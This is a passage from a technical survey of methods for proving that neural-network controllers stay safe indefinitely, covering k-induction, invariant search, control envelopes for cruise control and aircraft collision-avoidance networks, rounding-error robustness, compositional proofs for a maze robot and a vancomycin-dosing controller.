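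The bigger limitation is that such a model can't be used to prove that packet loss ever ends, because it allows heavy loss to continue whatever the sender does. Even proving that the sender eventually lowers its rate doesn't rule out the rate growing overall. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, give Aurora's update rule. An output a of zero or more multiplies the rate by 1 + αa, and a negative one divides it by 1 − αa, where α is a positive constant. The property proved at k = 5 requires only one decrease in every five steps. Repeating four outputs of 1 and one of −0.1 satisfies this, but the rate grows without limit while half the packets get lost. Ruling this out would require a condition on the rate over several steps, and proving that congestion ends would require equations describing how the connection behaves.

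Zangooei and colleagues object instead that earlier work such as whiRL checks properties around a few hand-picked inputs. This fairly describes Aurora's excellent conditions, where 20 inputs have ranges of 0.01 or 0.02 and the other ten are fixed at 1. It fits the poor conditions less well, since they include every sending ratio from 2 upwards.

Their own tool, diffRL, compares two passes through the same network on slightly different inputs. For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, they required that a change of at most 0.01 in the statistics should not turn a clear rate increase into a clear decrease. They proved this and two similar requirements with each input limited to 70% of its range, but all three were false over the full ranges. The proofs cover only about 4% of the volume of the input space, because 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. diffRL checks only single decisions, so it can't replace the liveness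 proofs.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) also uses k-induction, but on a spacecraft controller. The proofs divided the starting states into regions and needed k between 1 and 12, with a median of 3. Half of the subregions took under two seconds, but the slowest took over an hour. With the original network, which had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, many regions gave counterexamples for every k tried. Retraining produced a network that steers the spacecraft more directly to its goal, which made the proofs possible. Training a controller to be easier to verify may therefore work better than increasing k.

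### Searching for the strongest claim that holds

When a requirement is false, whiRL 2.0 can look for a weaker one that is true, which Amir and colleagues call an invariant. They call the method semi-automated because the user has to choose a template with one adjustable number. The tool then finds the number by binary search.

Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions. To find out by how much, the tool checks whether the output can be below some negative number. If it can, the tool tries a number further from zero; otherwise, it tries one closer. After a few seconds, the search returns a bound that the decrease never exceeds.

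A second search covers poor conditions. The user sets an upper limit for the sending ratio, such as 17, and the tool looks for a lower limit above which Aurora always reduces its rate. It first tries 9. If Aurora can still fail to reduce its rate when all the ratios are between 9 and 17, the tool tries 13 next. Otherwise it tries 5. This works because narrowing the range can only remove violations. However, if every check finds a violation, the published algorithm returns the upper limit, which it has never tested.

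Every state of Aurora is initial, so an invariant has to hold in every state, and these searches again need only one pass through the network. They don't solve the cart's problem, where the invariant has to separate reachable states from unreachable ones.

Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to similar rewards, but the versions behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Some failed to reduce the sending rate only when the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. In others, this failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

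Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, made this kind of search more general. In their tool Reinfier, users write a requirement as a short script, leave some numbers open, and choose how many steps to check. The tool then runs a binary search for breakpoints, the values of those numbers at which the verdict changes. It uses the violations it finds to speed up the search. For example, if the claim "the output stays above −2" fails with an output of −3.4, the search can continue from −3.4.

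Yang and colleagues use the breakpoints during training. For example, if a network should always give a positive output in some region, and the best provable lower bound improves from −5 to −2, training is making progress. A companion tool, Reintrainer, adjusts the rewards according to the remaining gap and continues until the verifier proves every requirement. These proofs cover only the number of steps in the script, so they don't by themselves show that the requirements hold for unlimited time.

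### Invariants suggested by a language model

A template helps only if someone already knows what form the invariant should take. For the cart, a person had to notice that p + 2v stays constant. For proofs about processor designs, Su and colleagues asked a language model, ChatGPT-5.2, to find the form.

One of their examples is a circuit that adds the same three numbers in two different orders. It first stores partial sums in four registers, r1 to r4, and then computes r1 + r2 and r3 + r4. The requirement is that the two final results always agree. With k = 1, the step case fails, because the solver can start from a state where the final results agree but the partial sums don't. Adding the invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 removes this state. (K-induction with k = 2 would also work here, because after one real step the partial sums always agree.)

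Their program works as follows:

1. It tries to prove the requirement and obtains a counterexample to the step case.
2. The language model reads the design and the counterexample, then proposes an additional invariant.
3. Bounded model checking looks for a reachable state that violates the proposal. If it finds one, the model has to revise the proposal.
4. The program checks that the proposal removes the counterexample and tries to prove everything together. If this fails, the new counterexample goes back to the model.

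As with any guessed invariant, a bad suggestion can't cause a false proof.

Su and colleagues tested this on three processors with 222 checks. Existing tools could not prove 76 of them within the limit of five hours per check. Of these 76, 43 were for two of the processors, and the new program proved all 43, although one took longer than the time limit. These results include multiplication and division only in simplified form, and eight checks with real arithmetic remained unsolved.

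On the third processor, it solved none of the 33 remaining checks. That processor handles one bit at a time, so an error may take close to 100 steps to appear, and bounded model checking often misses wrong suggestions. A control loop with many short steps could cause the same difficulty. Verifying such a loop would also require a network verifier in place of the solvers for digital circuits. Su and colleagues did not test their method on neural controllers.

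## Vertical aircraft collision avoidance: reusing a proof of a safe control rule

Templates and language models only produce candidate invariants, but for some machines engineers already have a proven one. They know, for example, when a car can still brake in time or an aircraft can safely descend. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a proof that a control rule is safe for unlimited time, then check that a neural network obeys the rule. They call this method VerSAILLE and tried it on cruise control, an airship, and a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

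### Programs that include motion

The proofs use differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix computer commands with physical motion. These hybrid programs have seven building blocks:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | set x to any value |
| ?Q | continue only if Q holds |
| {x' = f(x) & Q} | let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time while Q holds |
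| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α∗ | repeat α any number of times, possibly zero |

In this notation, x' is the rate of change of x, not its next value.

The formula [α] P means that P holds after every possible run of α. If α is a loop, this covers runs of any length. It also covers every moment in between, because a run may end at any point of the motion. A safety requirement for unlimited time therefore takes the form

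initial condition → [(controller; plant)∗] safe.

A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks such proofs, usually with a person guiding it.

### A rule that allows every safe action

In the cruise-control example, the car in front drives at constant speed, as in the polyhedra experiments. Let p be the gap between the cars and w the closing speed, which is positive when the gap shrinks. The controller chooses the braking b, which ranges from −A (full acceleration) to B (full braking). It gives a new command at least every T seconds, and a clock t measures the time since the last one. The plant is

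{p' = −w, w' = −b, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}.

A control envelope is a rule that allows every action known to be safe, instead of choosing one. Full braking needs a distance of w²/(2B) to stop the cars from getting closer, so the car can avoid a crash as long as

w² < 2Bp.

This condition is the loop invariant. (The published version also allows the two sides to be equal, but then a car that brakes fully can end with a gap of exactly zero, which counts as a crash.)

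The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other b if two conditions hold:

- At the end of the control period, the car can still brake in time: (w − Tb)² < 2B(p − Tw + bT²/2).
- If the cars stop getting closer during the period, the gap is still positive at that moment: w² < 2bp.

For example, suppose B is 5 m/s², T is 1 s, the gap is 50 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s. Full braking would take 40 m, so the car is inside the invariant. If it coasts for a second, the gap shrinks to 30 m and full braking still takes 40 m, so the envelope forbids coasting. It allows braking at about 2.4 m/s² or more. A network can brake at any rate in this range, for comfort or to save energy.

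The second condition matters at small gaps. If the gap is 0.45 metres and the closing speed is 2 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² for one second passes the first condition, because the gap is back to 0.45 metres at the end. But after half a second, the cars would have overlapped by 5 centimetres.

### The proof of the envelope

The proof requires the same three checks as for the braking cart. The first passes immediately because the invariant is also the initial condition. The last passes because w² is never negative, so the invariant implies p > 0.

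We still have to check that no allowed action leads out of the invariant. The quantity 2Bp − w² must stay positive, and it changes at the rate 2w(b − B). Under full braking it stays constant, as p + 2v did for the cart. Under weaker braking, it falls while the cars are getting closer and rises while they are moving apart. Its lowest value in a control period therefore comes at the start, at the end, or when the cars stop getting closer. The invariant ensures that the quantity is positive at the start, and the envelope's two conditions ensure this at the other two moments.

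This proof involves no neural network. It treats time as continuous, so it rules out collisions even between steps, and it allows commands to come at irregular intervals of at most T.

### One question about the network

VerSAILLE then uses a tool called ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action. For the car, this formula, Allowed(p, w, b), requires that b is B, or that b lies between −A and B and meets the two conditions. An open-loop verifier then looks for a gap and a closing speed that satisfy

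w² < 2Bp ∧ ¬Allowed(p, w, N(p, w)),

where N(p, w) is the network's output. If there is no solution, the network can replace the envelope in the safety proof. Teuber and colleagues prove this by induction: inside the invariant, the network chooses only actions that the envelope allows, and the envelope's proof guarantees that such actions keep the loop inside.

Unlike an ordinary invariant check, this query omits the plant's equations because the envelope's proof already accounts for them. One query about a single pass is therefore enough, and if the developers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the query. The theorem covers networks with many kinds of neurons, including smooth ones, but the published tool, N³V, handles only ReLU networks.

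A solution to the query does not prove that the loop is unsafe. This is true of any failed induction step, and here the envelope may also exclude an action that would have been safe.

Networks also behave unpredictably outside the range of their training data, so VerSAILLE lets the user limit each variable to a range. The theorem then covers only runs that stay within these ranges. For cruise control, the limit on the gap was 100, so the guarantee ends if the car falls further behind.

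### Breaking a curved formula into linear queries

The query contains w² and the product of b and p, so it describes regions with curved edges. Most network verifiers accept only regions with straight edges, and they take one input region at a time with a list of bad output regions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks the query into pieces of this form and then checks the answers against the original curves.

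It first adds linear bounds to each curved condition. Suppose B is 100 and the closing speed is between 0 and 100. A gap of more than 50 is then always enough for the car to brake in time, and a gap of more than 12.5 is enough if the closing speed is at most 50. The original condition stays in the formula, so adding these bounds does not change the formula's meaning.

Next, Mosaic splits the inputs into regions that do not overlap and collects all the bad outputs for each region. Without this grouping, a verifier would analyse the same inputs again for every combination of conditions. In a small example by Teuber and colleagues, seven bad regions correspond to three input regions, so Mosaic needs three queries instead of seven.

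The reduction is larger for the aircraft networks. One query has 110 distinct conditions, and its logical structure allows up to 39 trillion combinations of them. Most of these combinations are contradictory, for example because they require a speed to be both above 50 and below 40. Mosaic discards these, as other tools would, which leaves about 66,700. Grouping them by input region then reduces the number of network queries to about 19,000, a factor of about 3.5.

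Because the linear bounds are looser than the curves, the verifier may report false counterexamples. To test one, Mosaic takes the surrounding region where the ReLU network is linear, replaces the network with that linear function, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the region contains a violation of the original curved conditions. The solver then handles only one variable per network input, or two for cruise control. Keeping this number small matters because the time for exact methods with curved conditions can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

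Mosaic repeats this until it has examined every suspicious region. Its answer to the query is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. The analyses took between 47 seconds and five minutes, depending on the network and on how closely the linear bounds followed the curves. Tighter bounds sometimes slowed the analysis because they produced more pieces.

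The larger network produced actions outside the envelope for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations started in these regions of the input space ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08 with closing speeds up to 2. The proof covers all other states in the given ranges. A simple backup controller could brake fully in the remaining region without weakening the guarantee, because the envelope always allows full braking.

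They also gave the query, with the whole network written out as a formula, to six general solvers. None solved it for either the original or the retrained network within 12 hours, while N³V took 87 and 124 seconds.

Another experiment used NNV, a tool for bounded reachability, to check whether any trace leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved edge, so Teuber and colleagues had to leave out a strip of states next to it. With some settings, NNV "verified" part of the state space for both the retrained network and the original one, which they knew to be unsafe. In the omitted states, the car has the least room to brake, so a wrong action is most likely to cause a crash there.

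The airship experiment shows why good test results can be misleading. A network learned to steer around obstacles in gusty wind and did not crash in a test of 30,000 time steps. N³V then analyzed the network for 4.1 hours, found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and confirmed violations in 72 regions. The test drew gusts at random, so it was unlikely to include the extremely rare sequences that lead to a crash, whereas the envelope has to allow for every sequence.

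### Eight networks for climbing and descending

A system related to the horizontal networks in the backward search recommends changes in vertical speed instead of turns. Its nine advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and three strengths each of climbing and descending. As in the horizontal system, the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons.

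Jeannin and colleagues had already proved in dL that an envelope for such advisories is safe, meaning that the aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, in which they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The model assumes that the pilot follows each advisory with at least a minimum acceleration. For "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft climbs at that rate. For a strengthened advisory, the minimum is a third of gravity.

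Teuber and colleagues checked the networks against this envelope for an intruder in level flight. They covered height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times from 40 down to 6 seconds before the possible collision:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Run time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
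| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

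The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because a region can be large or tiny.

For "do not climb", the linear bounds alone produced false counterexamples that only the exact checks could rule out. An incomplete method with the same bounds would have left this case undecided.

In one counterexample, the pilot has followed an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network recommends descending at that rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that they could have avoided. Such a late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft barely changes height in the time left. By a rough calculation, an aircraft accelerating at a third of gravity needs about 4.7 seconds to switch from the climb to the descent, and by then it is back at the height where it began the reversal. After six seconds, it is only about 33 feet below that height,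 whereas it would have been 150 feet above it if it had kept climbing.

Another counterexample involves no reversal. The aircraft is already following an advisory to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, and the network leads it into a near mid-air collision by repeating that advisory.

### What the two safe results cover

A guarantee for the whole system would require all the networks to pass, so the two safe networks are not enough. Suppose that "do not climb" is in force and the network for that advisory recommends climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The proof shows that this advice is safe to follow, but the next advisory comes from a different network, which is one of the six unsafe ones.

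The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict", as earlier work on the envelope did. This advisory requires nothing of the pilot, so the model can't predict where the aircraft will go. Because of this omission, a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would pass every check without ever warning a pilot. The results therefore apply only to the warnings that the networks give.

An intruder that climbs or descends is harder to avoid. Teuber and colleagues did not analyse this case exhaustively, but they found counterexamples even for the two networks that are safe when the intruder flies level.

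These networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. Some tests of image classifiers use much larger networks, but those tests usually cover only inputs close to a given image, while Mosaic has to cover every state in the invariant. Teuber and colleagues report that related methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings.

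### When the arithmetic is not exact

All these proofs treat the network's output as an exact real number. In practice, a controller rounds its results, especially on cheap hardware that stores numbers with few digits. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* had combined safety checks with bounds on rounding errors, but only for a limited time. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extend VerSAILLE to cover these errors for unlimited time.

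Even a tiny error can make a proven envelope unsafe. One of their examples is a robot that drives towards a wall and can't reverse. With exact arithmetic, it is safe if it never chooses a speed that would take it into the wall before the next command. But if each speed may be off by a millimetre per second, a robot that stops one metre from the wall can creep forward and reach it after 1,000 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, so no safety margin is large enough for unlimited time, though a proof over a bounded time might not reveal the problem. If the robot can reverse, it can correct the drift.

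The cruise-control envelope has a similar weakness because it relies on perfect braking. With a gap of 40.1 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and full braking at 5 m/s², the car stops getting closer after 40 metres. If the brakes deliver 1% less, it needs 40.4 metres and crashes.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe the problem as a game in which one player, Demon, chooses an action and the other, Angel, then adds any error up to a fixed limit. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win. Their sufficient test for this is that every state inside the invariant has an action that the envelope still allows after any such error. The network must pass a stricter test, in which the action it chooses in each of these states must remain allowed. Both tests are questions in ordinary arithmetic, so the same tools can answer them.

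The envelope test comes first because no network can pass if the envelope is not robust. Without this test, developers could respond to a failed proof by repeatedly retraining the network when they should be changing the envelope. A failed envelope test, like a failed query, is not always conclusive.

They revised the cruise-control envelope so that it no longer relies on exact full braking, and then repeated the proof for the retrained network. They also checked a new cruise-control network that chooses between three actions, and the two safe aircraft networks:

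| Network | Check with exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Generating the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any braking value | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

All four proofs succeeded. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert conclude that the errors add no significant overhead. That is fair for three of the networks, but the first check took more than four times as long with the errors as without them.

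When a network chooses between a few actions, an arbitrarily small error can change its choice if two scores are almost equal. The rounded network may therefore choose a different action from the exact one. The proof shows that wherever this could happen, the envelope also allows the other action.

The last column in the table shows how long the tool Daisy took to produce code for each network. Daisy chooses how many binary digits to use for each number and guarantees that the total rounding error stays within the limit from the safety proof. A larger permitted error allows shorter numbers and faster code. For the robot, a 32-digit version took 68 machine cycles per command, while a version with at most 17 digits took 30 and was still safe. The savings for the four networks were much smaller. The code for the aircraft networks used about 5 to 6% fewer digits than a version with the same precision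 everywhere, and it was no faster.

In the four proofs for the car and aircraft experiments, the errors affect only the network's output. The method can also handle errors in the sensor readings, and the robot example includes them.

### Where the envelope comes from

VerSAILLE and its extension to rounding errors both need an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Such proofs exist for some cars, trains, aircraft and robots. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* adds a dL model of highway driving that rules out collisions for unlimited time. For a new machine, though, writing an envelope and proving it safe can be harder than checking the network.

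*CESAR* (2023) automates part of this work. The user describes the plant, the safety requirement and the available actions, but leaves blanks for the conditions under which each action is safe. For a train that must stop before the end of its track, the program finds that braking is always safe and works out how much track must remain for the train to accelerate safely. It also fills in the invariant. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) addresses the same task for hybrid games, where an opponent makes some of the choices.

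*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a control strategy that stays safe however often the loop repeats, and then translates the strategy into formal conditions. Its prompt specifies simple strategies and allows ones that work only from special starting conditions, such as an equilibrium. This makes a proof easier to find, but an envelope for a neural controller should cover many states, so that the guarantee applies broadly, and allow many actions, so that it doesn't reject safe networks.

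## A maze robot and a drug-dosing controller: proving the environment and the network separately

A developer without a proven control envelope may still be able to guess an invariant, but must then check that no step leaves it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) split this check into one for the network and one for the plant, which they call the environment.

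### Why a single query is hard

Let I(s) mean that state s lies in the candidate invariant, and let E(s, a, s') mean that the environment can move from s to s' when the network chooses action a. The candidate is inductive if

I(s) ∧ a = N(s) ∧ E(s, a, s') ⇒ I(s').

General solvers such as Z3 accept this formula but handle large networks badly, as in the planning experiments. Network verifiers handle the neurons well, but most accept only separate conditions on the input and the output, not a condition such as x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95 that combines the two.

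Zhou and Tripakis also tried to encode the environment as part of the network, but the verifiers did not support the necessary operations, such as adding the network's input to its output. Cai and colleagues did join a network and a plant in this way for the taxiing aircraft, though it took considerable effort. An environment with several possible next states is even harder to encode, because a network gives only one output for each input.

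### A predicate between the network and the environment

The solution is an intermediate condition B(s, a) on states and actions, which Zhou and Tripakis call a bridge predicate. It has to pass two checks:

- **Network check:** I(s) ∧ a = N(s) ⇒ B(s, a)
- **Environment check:** B(s, a) ∧ E(s, a, s') ⇒ I(s')

Together, the two checks prove that the candidate invariant is inductive. Take any state s in the invariant, and let a be the network's action in s. The network check guarantees that B(s, a) holds, and the environment check then guarantees that every possible next state is in the invariant.

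Zhou and Tripakis illustrate this with a counter s that starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and 3. If the network's output is negative, the environment adds 1 to the counter, and otherwise it resets the counter to 0. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. For the invariant "s is between 0 and 3", a bridge can be too weak, too strong or right:

| Bridge predicate | Network check | Environment check |
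|---|---|---|
| a is −1 or 1 | passes | fails: s = 3 with a = −1 leads to 4 |
| s is between 0 and 3, and a = 1 | fails: the network outputs −1 at s = 0 | passes |
| s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1 | passes | passes |

No condition on the action alone would work here, because −1 is safe at 2 but not at 3.

If a candidate is inductive, "s is in the invariant and a = N(s)" is always a suitable bridge. But this bridge contains the whole network, so the environment check would be as hard as the original query. A useful bridge leaves out most of the network's details. For the braking cart, with the invariant v ≥ 0 and p + 2v ≤ 1, the bridge only needs to add that the network reduces the speed by an amount a between v/2 and v. The new speed v − a then stays non-negative, and p' + 2v' = p + 3v − 2a is at most p + 2v. Any network that brakes within this range keeps the cart safe, so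 the bridge acts as a small control envelope.

### Finding the bridge by splitting the invariant

The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis starts with the whole invariant as a single piece and repeats these steps:

1. Take a piece, and let the network verifier AutoLiRPA compute a range that contains all the network's outputs on it.
2. Let Z3 check whether every state in the piece, combined with every action in the range, leads back into the invariant. If so, add "the state is in this piece and the action is in this range" to the bridge.
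3. Otherwise, check whether all these combinations lead out of the invariant. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither holds, cut the piece in half along every dimension and put the new pieces in the queue.

When no pieces are left, the candidate is inductive. The network check needs no query of its own, because AutoLiRPA's ranges guarantee it.

Suppose the invariant requires x to stay between 0.25 and 0.95, and each control step adds 0.1a to x, where a is the network's output. On a piece with x from 0.6 to 0.95, a lies between −2 and 1. Combining x = 0.95 with a = 1 gives 1.05, so step 2 fails, although the network may never choose that action there. If the piece is split at 0.775, a might lie between −2 and −0.1 on the right half. The next x is then between 0.575 and 0.94, so that half passes.

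This pairing of any state with any action also gives a cell graph edges for transitions that can't happen. But here a step only has to end somewhere in the invariant, so the method doesn't round the result to whole cells, and the errors don't build up from step to step.

The splitting may never end. For example, a state on the slanted edge p + 2v = 1 of the braking cart's invariant may lie in a piece whose slowest speed is u. The range for this piece includes braking by only u/2. Applying that braking to the state gives p' + 2v' = 1 + v − u, which is outside the invariant whenever v exceeds u. Smaller pieces reduce the excess but never remove it. The real successors stay inside the invariant, so step 3 never applies either. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that the algorithm may not terminate, though it did in all their experiments. These used a box as the candidate, and splitting ends quickly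 if the network steers inwards from the edges by some margin.

### The maze experiments

The "maze" is a rectangle without inner walls. The state is the robot's position (x, y), and the network's outputs a and b move it by 0.1a and 0.1b. The robot starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It should reach the square where x and y are both between 0.8 and 0.9, while keeping x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95.

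In a noisy version, the environment multiplies each move by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version and compared their method with a single Z3 query, which they stopped after an hour:

| Neurons (two layers) | Exact moves: single query | Exact moves: split proof | Noisy moves: single query | Noisy moves: split proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | 40 s | 0.83 s |
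| 2 × 40 | 114 s | 0.70 s | 297 s | 0.66 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.52 s | 3,002 s | 0.42 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | timeout | 0.46 s |
| 2 × 64 | timeout | 0.76 s | timeout | 0.61 s |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.21 s (refuted) | timeout | 1.43 s |
| 2 × 256 | timeout | 1.68 s | timeout | 1.18 s |
| 2 × 512 | timeout | 3.04 s | timeout | 2.30 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.94 s | timeout | 5.23 s |

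The time depends more on the number of cuts than on the size of the network. With exact moves, the largest network needed 38 cuts, while the one with 512 neurons per layer needed 60 and took longer.

The speed-up is real, but Z3 is a weak baseline and the task is small. The task has two state variables, so each cut produces four pieces, but a task with twelve would produce 4,096. The noise doesn't make the property harder to prove, because a shortened move ends on the straight line between the old position and the full move's end point, and if both of those points are in the rectangle, so is the line between them.

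For the network with 128 neurons per layer, the method refuted the candidate rectangle, but this doesn't show that the loop is unsafe. NNV, a tool for bounded reachability, proved safety for at least 50 steps for seven of the nine networks with exact moves, including this one. A different rectangle might prove the loop safe for unlimited time. The method did not verify safety for this network, although the paper's appendix claims that it did so in every tested case.

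### Deriving the condition on the network by hand

For some plants, a person can work out from the equations what the network has to do. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position and returns a change in its sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, it must satisfy

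|N(current, previous) + 2 · current − previous| < 1.25.

Inserting this into the car's equations cancels the old positions and velocities. The network then contributes less than 1.25 to the next position, the wind at most 1, and the two sensor errors together at most 0.75, so the car is always less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is therefore below 3.25 in size, and the condition applies again at the following step.

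### Vancomycin: a limit on every dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of it can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

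The patient model treats the body as a single volume V. The body absorbs a swallowed dose at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. A dose D adds this much to the concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The concentration from a single dose rises until t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. Because the model's equations are linear, the total concentration is exactly the sum over all doses so far. The sum therefore provides no extra safety margin, although both papers on this case call it an over-approximation on the grounds that the body eliminates more drug when the total is higher.

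The safe range runs from 0 to a limit C_safe. The invariant is that at each dosing time the concentration lies in this range and every earlier dose is past its peak, which requires an interval between doses of at least t*. For every concentration c in the range, the network must satisfy

c + C(N(c), t*) ≤ C_safe.

The other four inputs may take any value in their permitted ranges. Between two dosing times, the contributions of earlier doses only fall, and the new dose adds no more than its peak, so the total stays within the limit. By the next dosing time, the new dose is past its peak too, so the same argument applies to the next interval.

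A file that Daggitt and colleagues print for the same case sets kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10, with a dosing interval of 2 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, each unit of the dose raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. The condition allows a dose of up to about 722 for a patient with no drug in the blood, and up to about 241 at a concentration of 20. Less than 1% of a dose's peak remains at the next dosing time, so this example hardly tests what happens when doses build up, although the proof also covers patients in whom they do.

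The file gives no units, but the concentration limit of 30 is probably in micrograms per millilitre. *Development and Validation of a Residual Deep Neural Network for Predicting Vancomycin* gives a target of 10 to 20 in that unit for children just before the next dose. Sirman and colleagues measure concentrations in millimoles per litre, but 30 millimoles per litre would be over 40 grams of vancomycin per litre of blood, which is implausible.

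### Which tool proved which part

The developers wrote the condition on the network in Vehicle, a specification language that translates it for two other tools:

- **Marabou**, the network verifier, proved that the network meets the condition for all inputs in the permitted ranges.
- **Rocq**, a program that checks every step of a proof written by people, confirmed that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses. This proof has about 1,200 lines.

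Marabou can't handle the exponentials in the condition because their exact values may be irrational. Its query uses slightly larger or smaller decimal numbers instead, and Rocq proves that these are valid bounds.

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues offer a way to remove part of this risk by checking the verifier's proofs with a program that is itself proved correct. In VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues used a theorem proved on paper to connect the results about the network and the plant.

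Marabou also can't handle some of the required inequalities exactly. The developers therefore added a small constant to the network's output when they exported it, so that every dose is slightly above zero. They also required the dose to stay below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. At the limit, even a dose that small would be too much, so the proof treats it as zero, and a real device would have to do the same.

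### What the proof guarantees, and for which patient

For a patient who matches the model, the vancomycin concentration never exceeds the limit, even between doses, however long the treatment lasts. But the proof covers only this upper limit. A network that gave everyone almost no vancomycin would also stay below it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats infections.

The formal theorem also leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The network receives this concentration for its first decision, but the sum includes only the doses given afterwards. The same induction should work with the initial amount included, provided that amount is already falling.

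If a patient differs from the model, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the kidneys eliminate the drug only half as fast, so kₑ is 1.75 instead of 3.5. A first dose of 722 would then raise the concentration to about 40, a third above the limit. An accurate measurement before each dose would keep such errors from building up, because a higher reading lowers the permitted dose. In the proof, however, the network receives the concentration calculated from the model. If a real reading is 2 units too low, the peak can be 2 units above the limit.

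The proof also holds only for the ranges Marabou checked, which were temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. These ranges exclude patients with higher fevers and many healthy people, whose counts are often below 7,500. A patient who recovers may therefore move outside the checked ranges.

Doctors usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein, not by mouth. *nlmixr2's Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* describes a model of intravenous dosing based on 28 heart surgery patients. The model has two compartments instead of one, and elimination depends on kidney function and a blood protein. Sirman and colleagues believe their argument extends to other equations with a global peak. The extension would also require that each dose's contribution never rise again after the next dosing time.

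### Who has to supply the invariant

The methods differ in how much a person must work out before the tools can start:

| Loop | Source of the invariant | Source of the condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | a rectangle chosen by the user | computed by splitting the rectangle |
| Car in a crosswind | derived by hand | derived by hand |
| Vancomycin | derived by hand from the dose equations | derived by hand |
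| Cars and aircraft in VerSAILLE | an existing proof of a control envelope | computed from the envelope |

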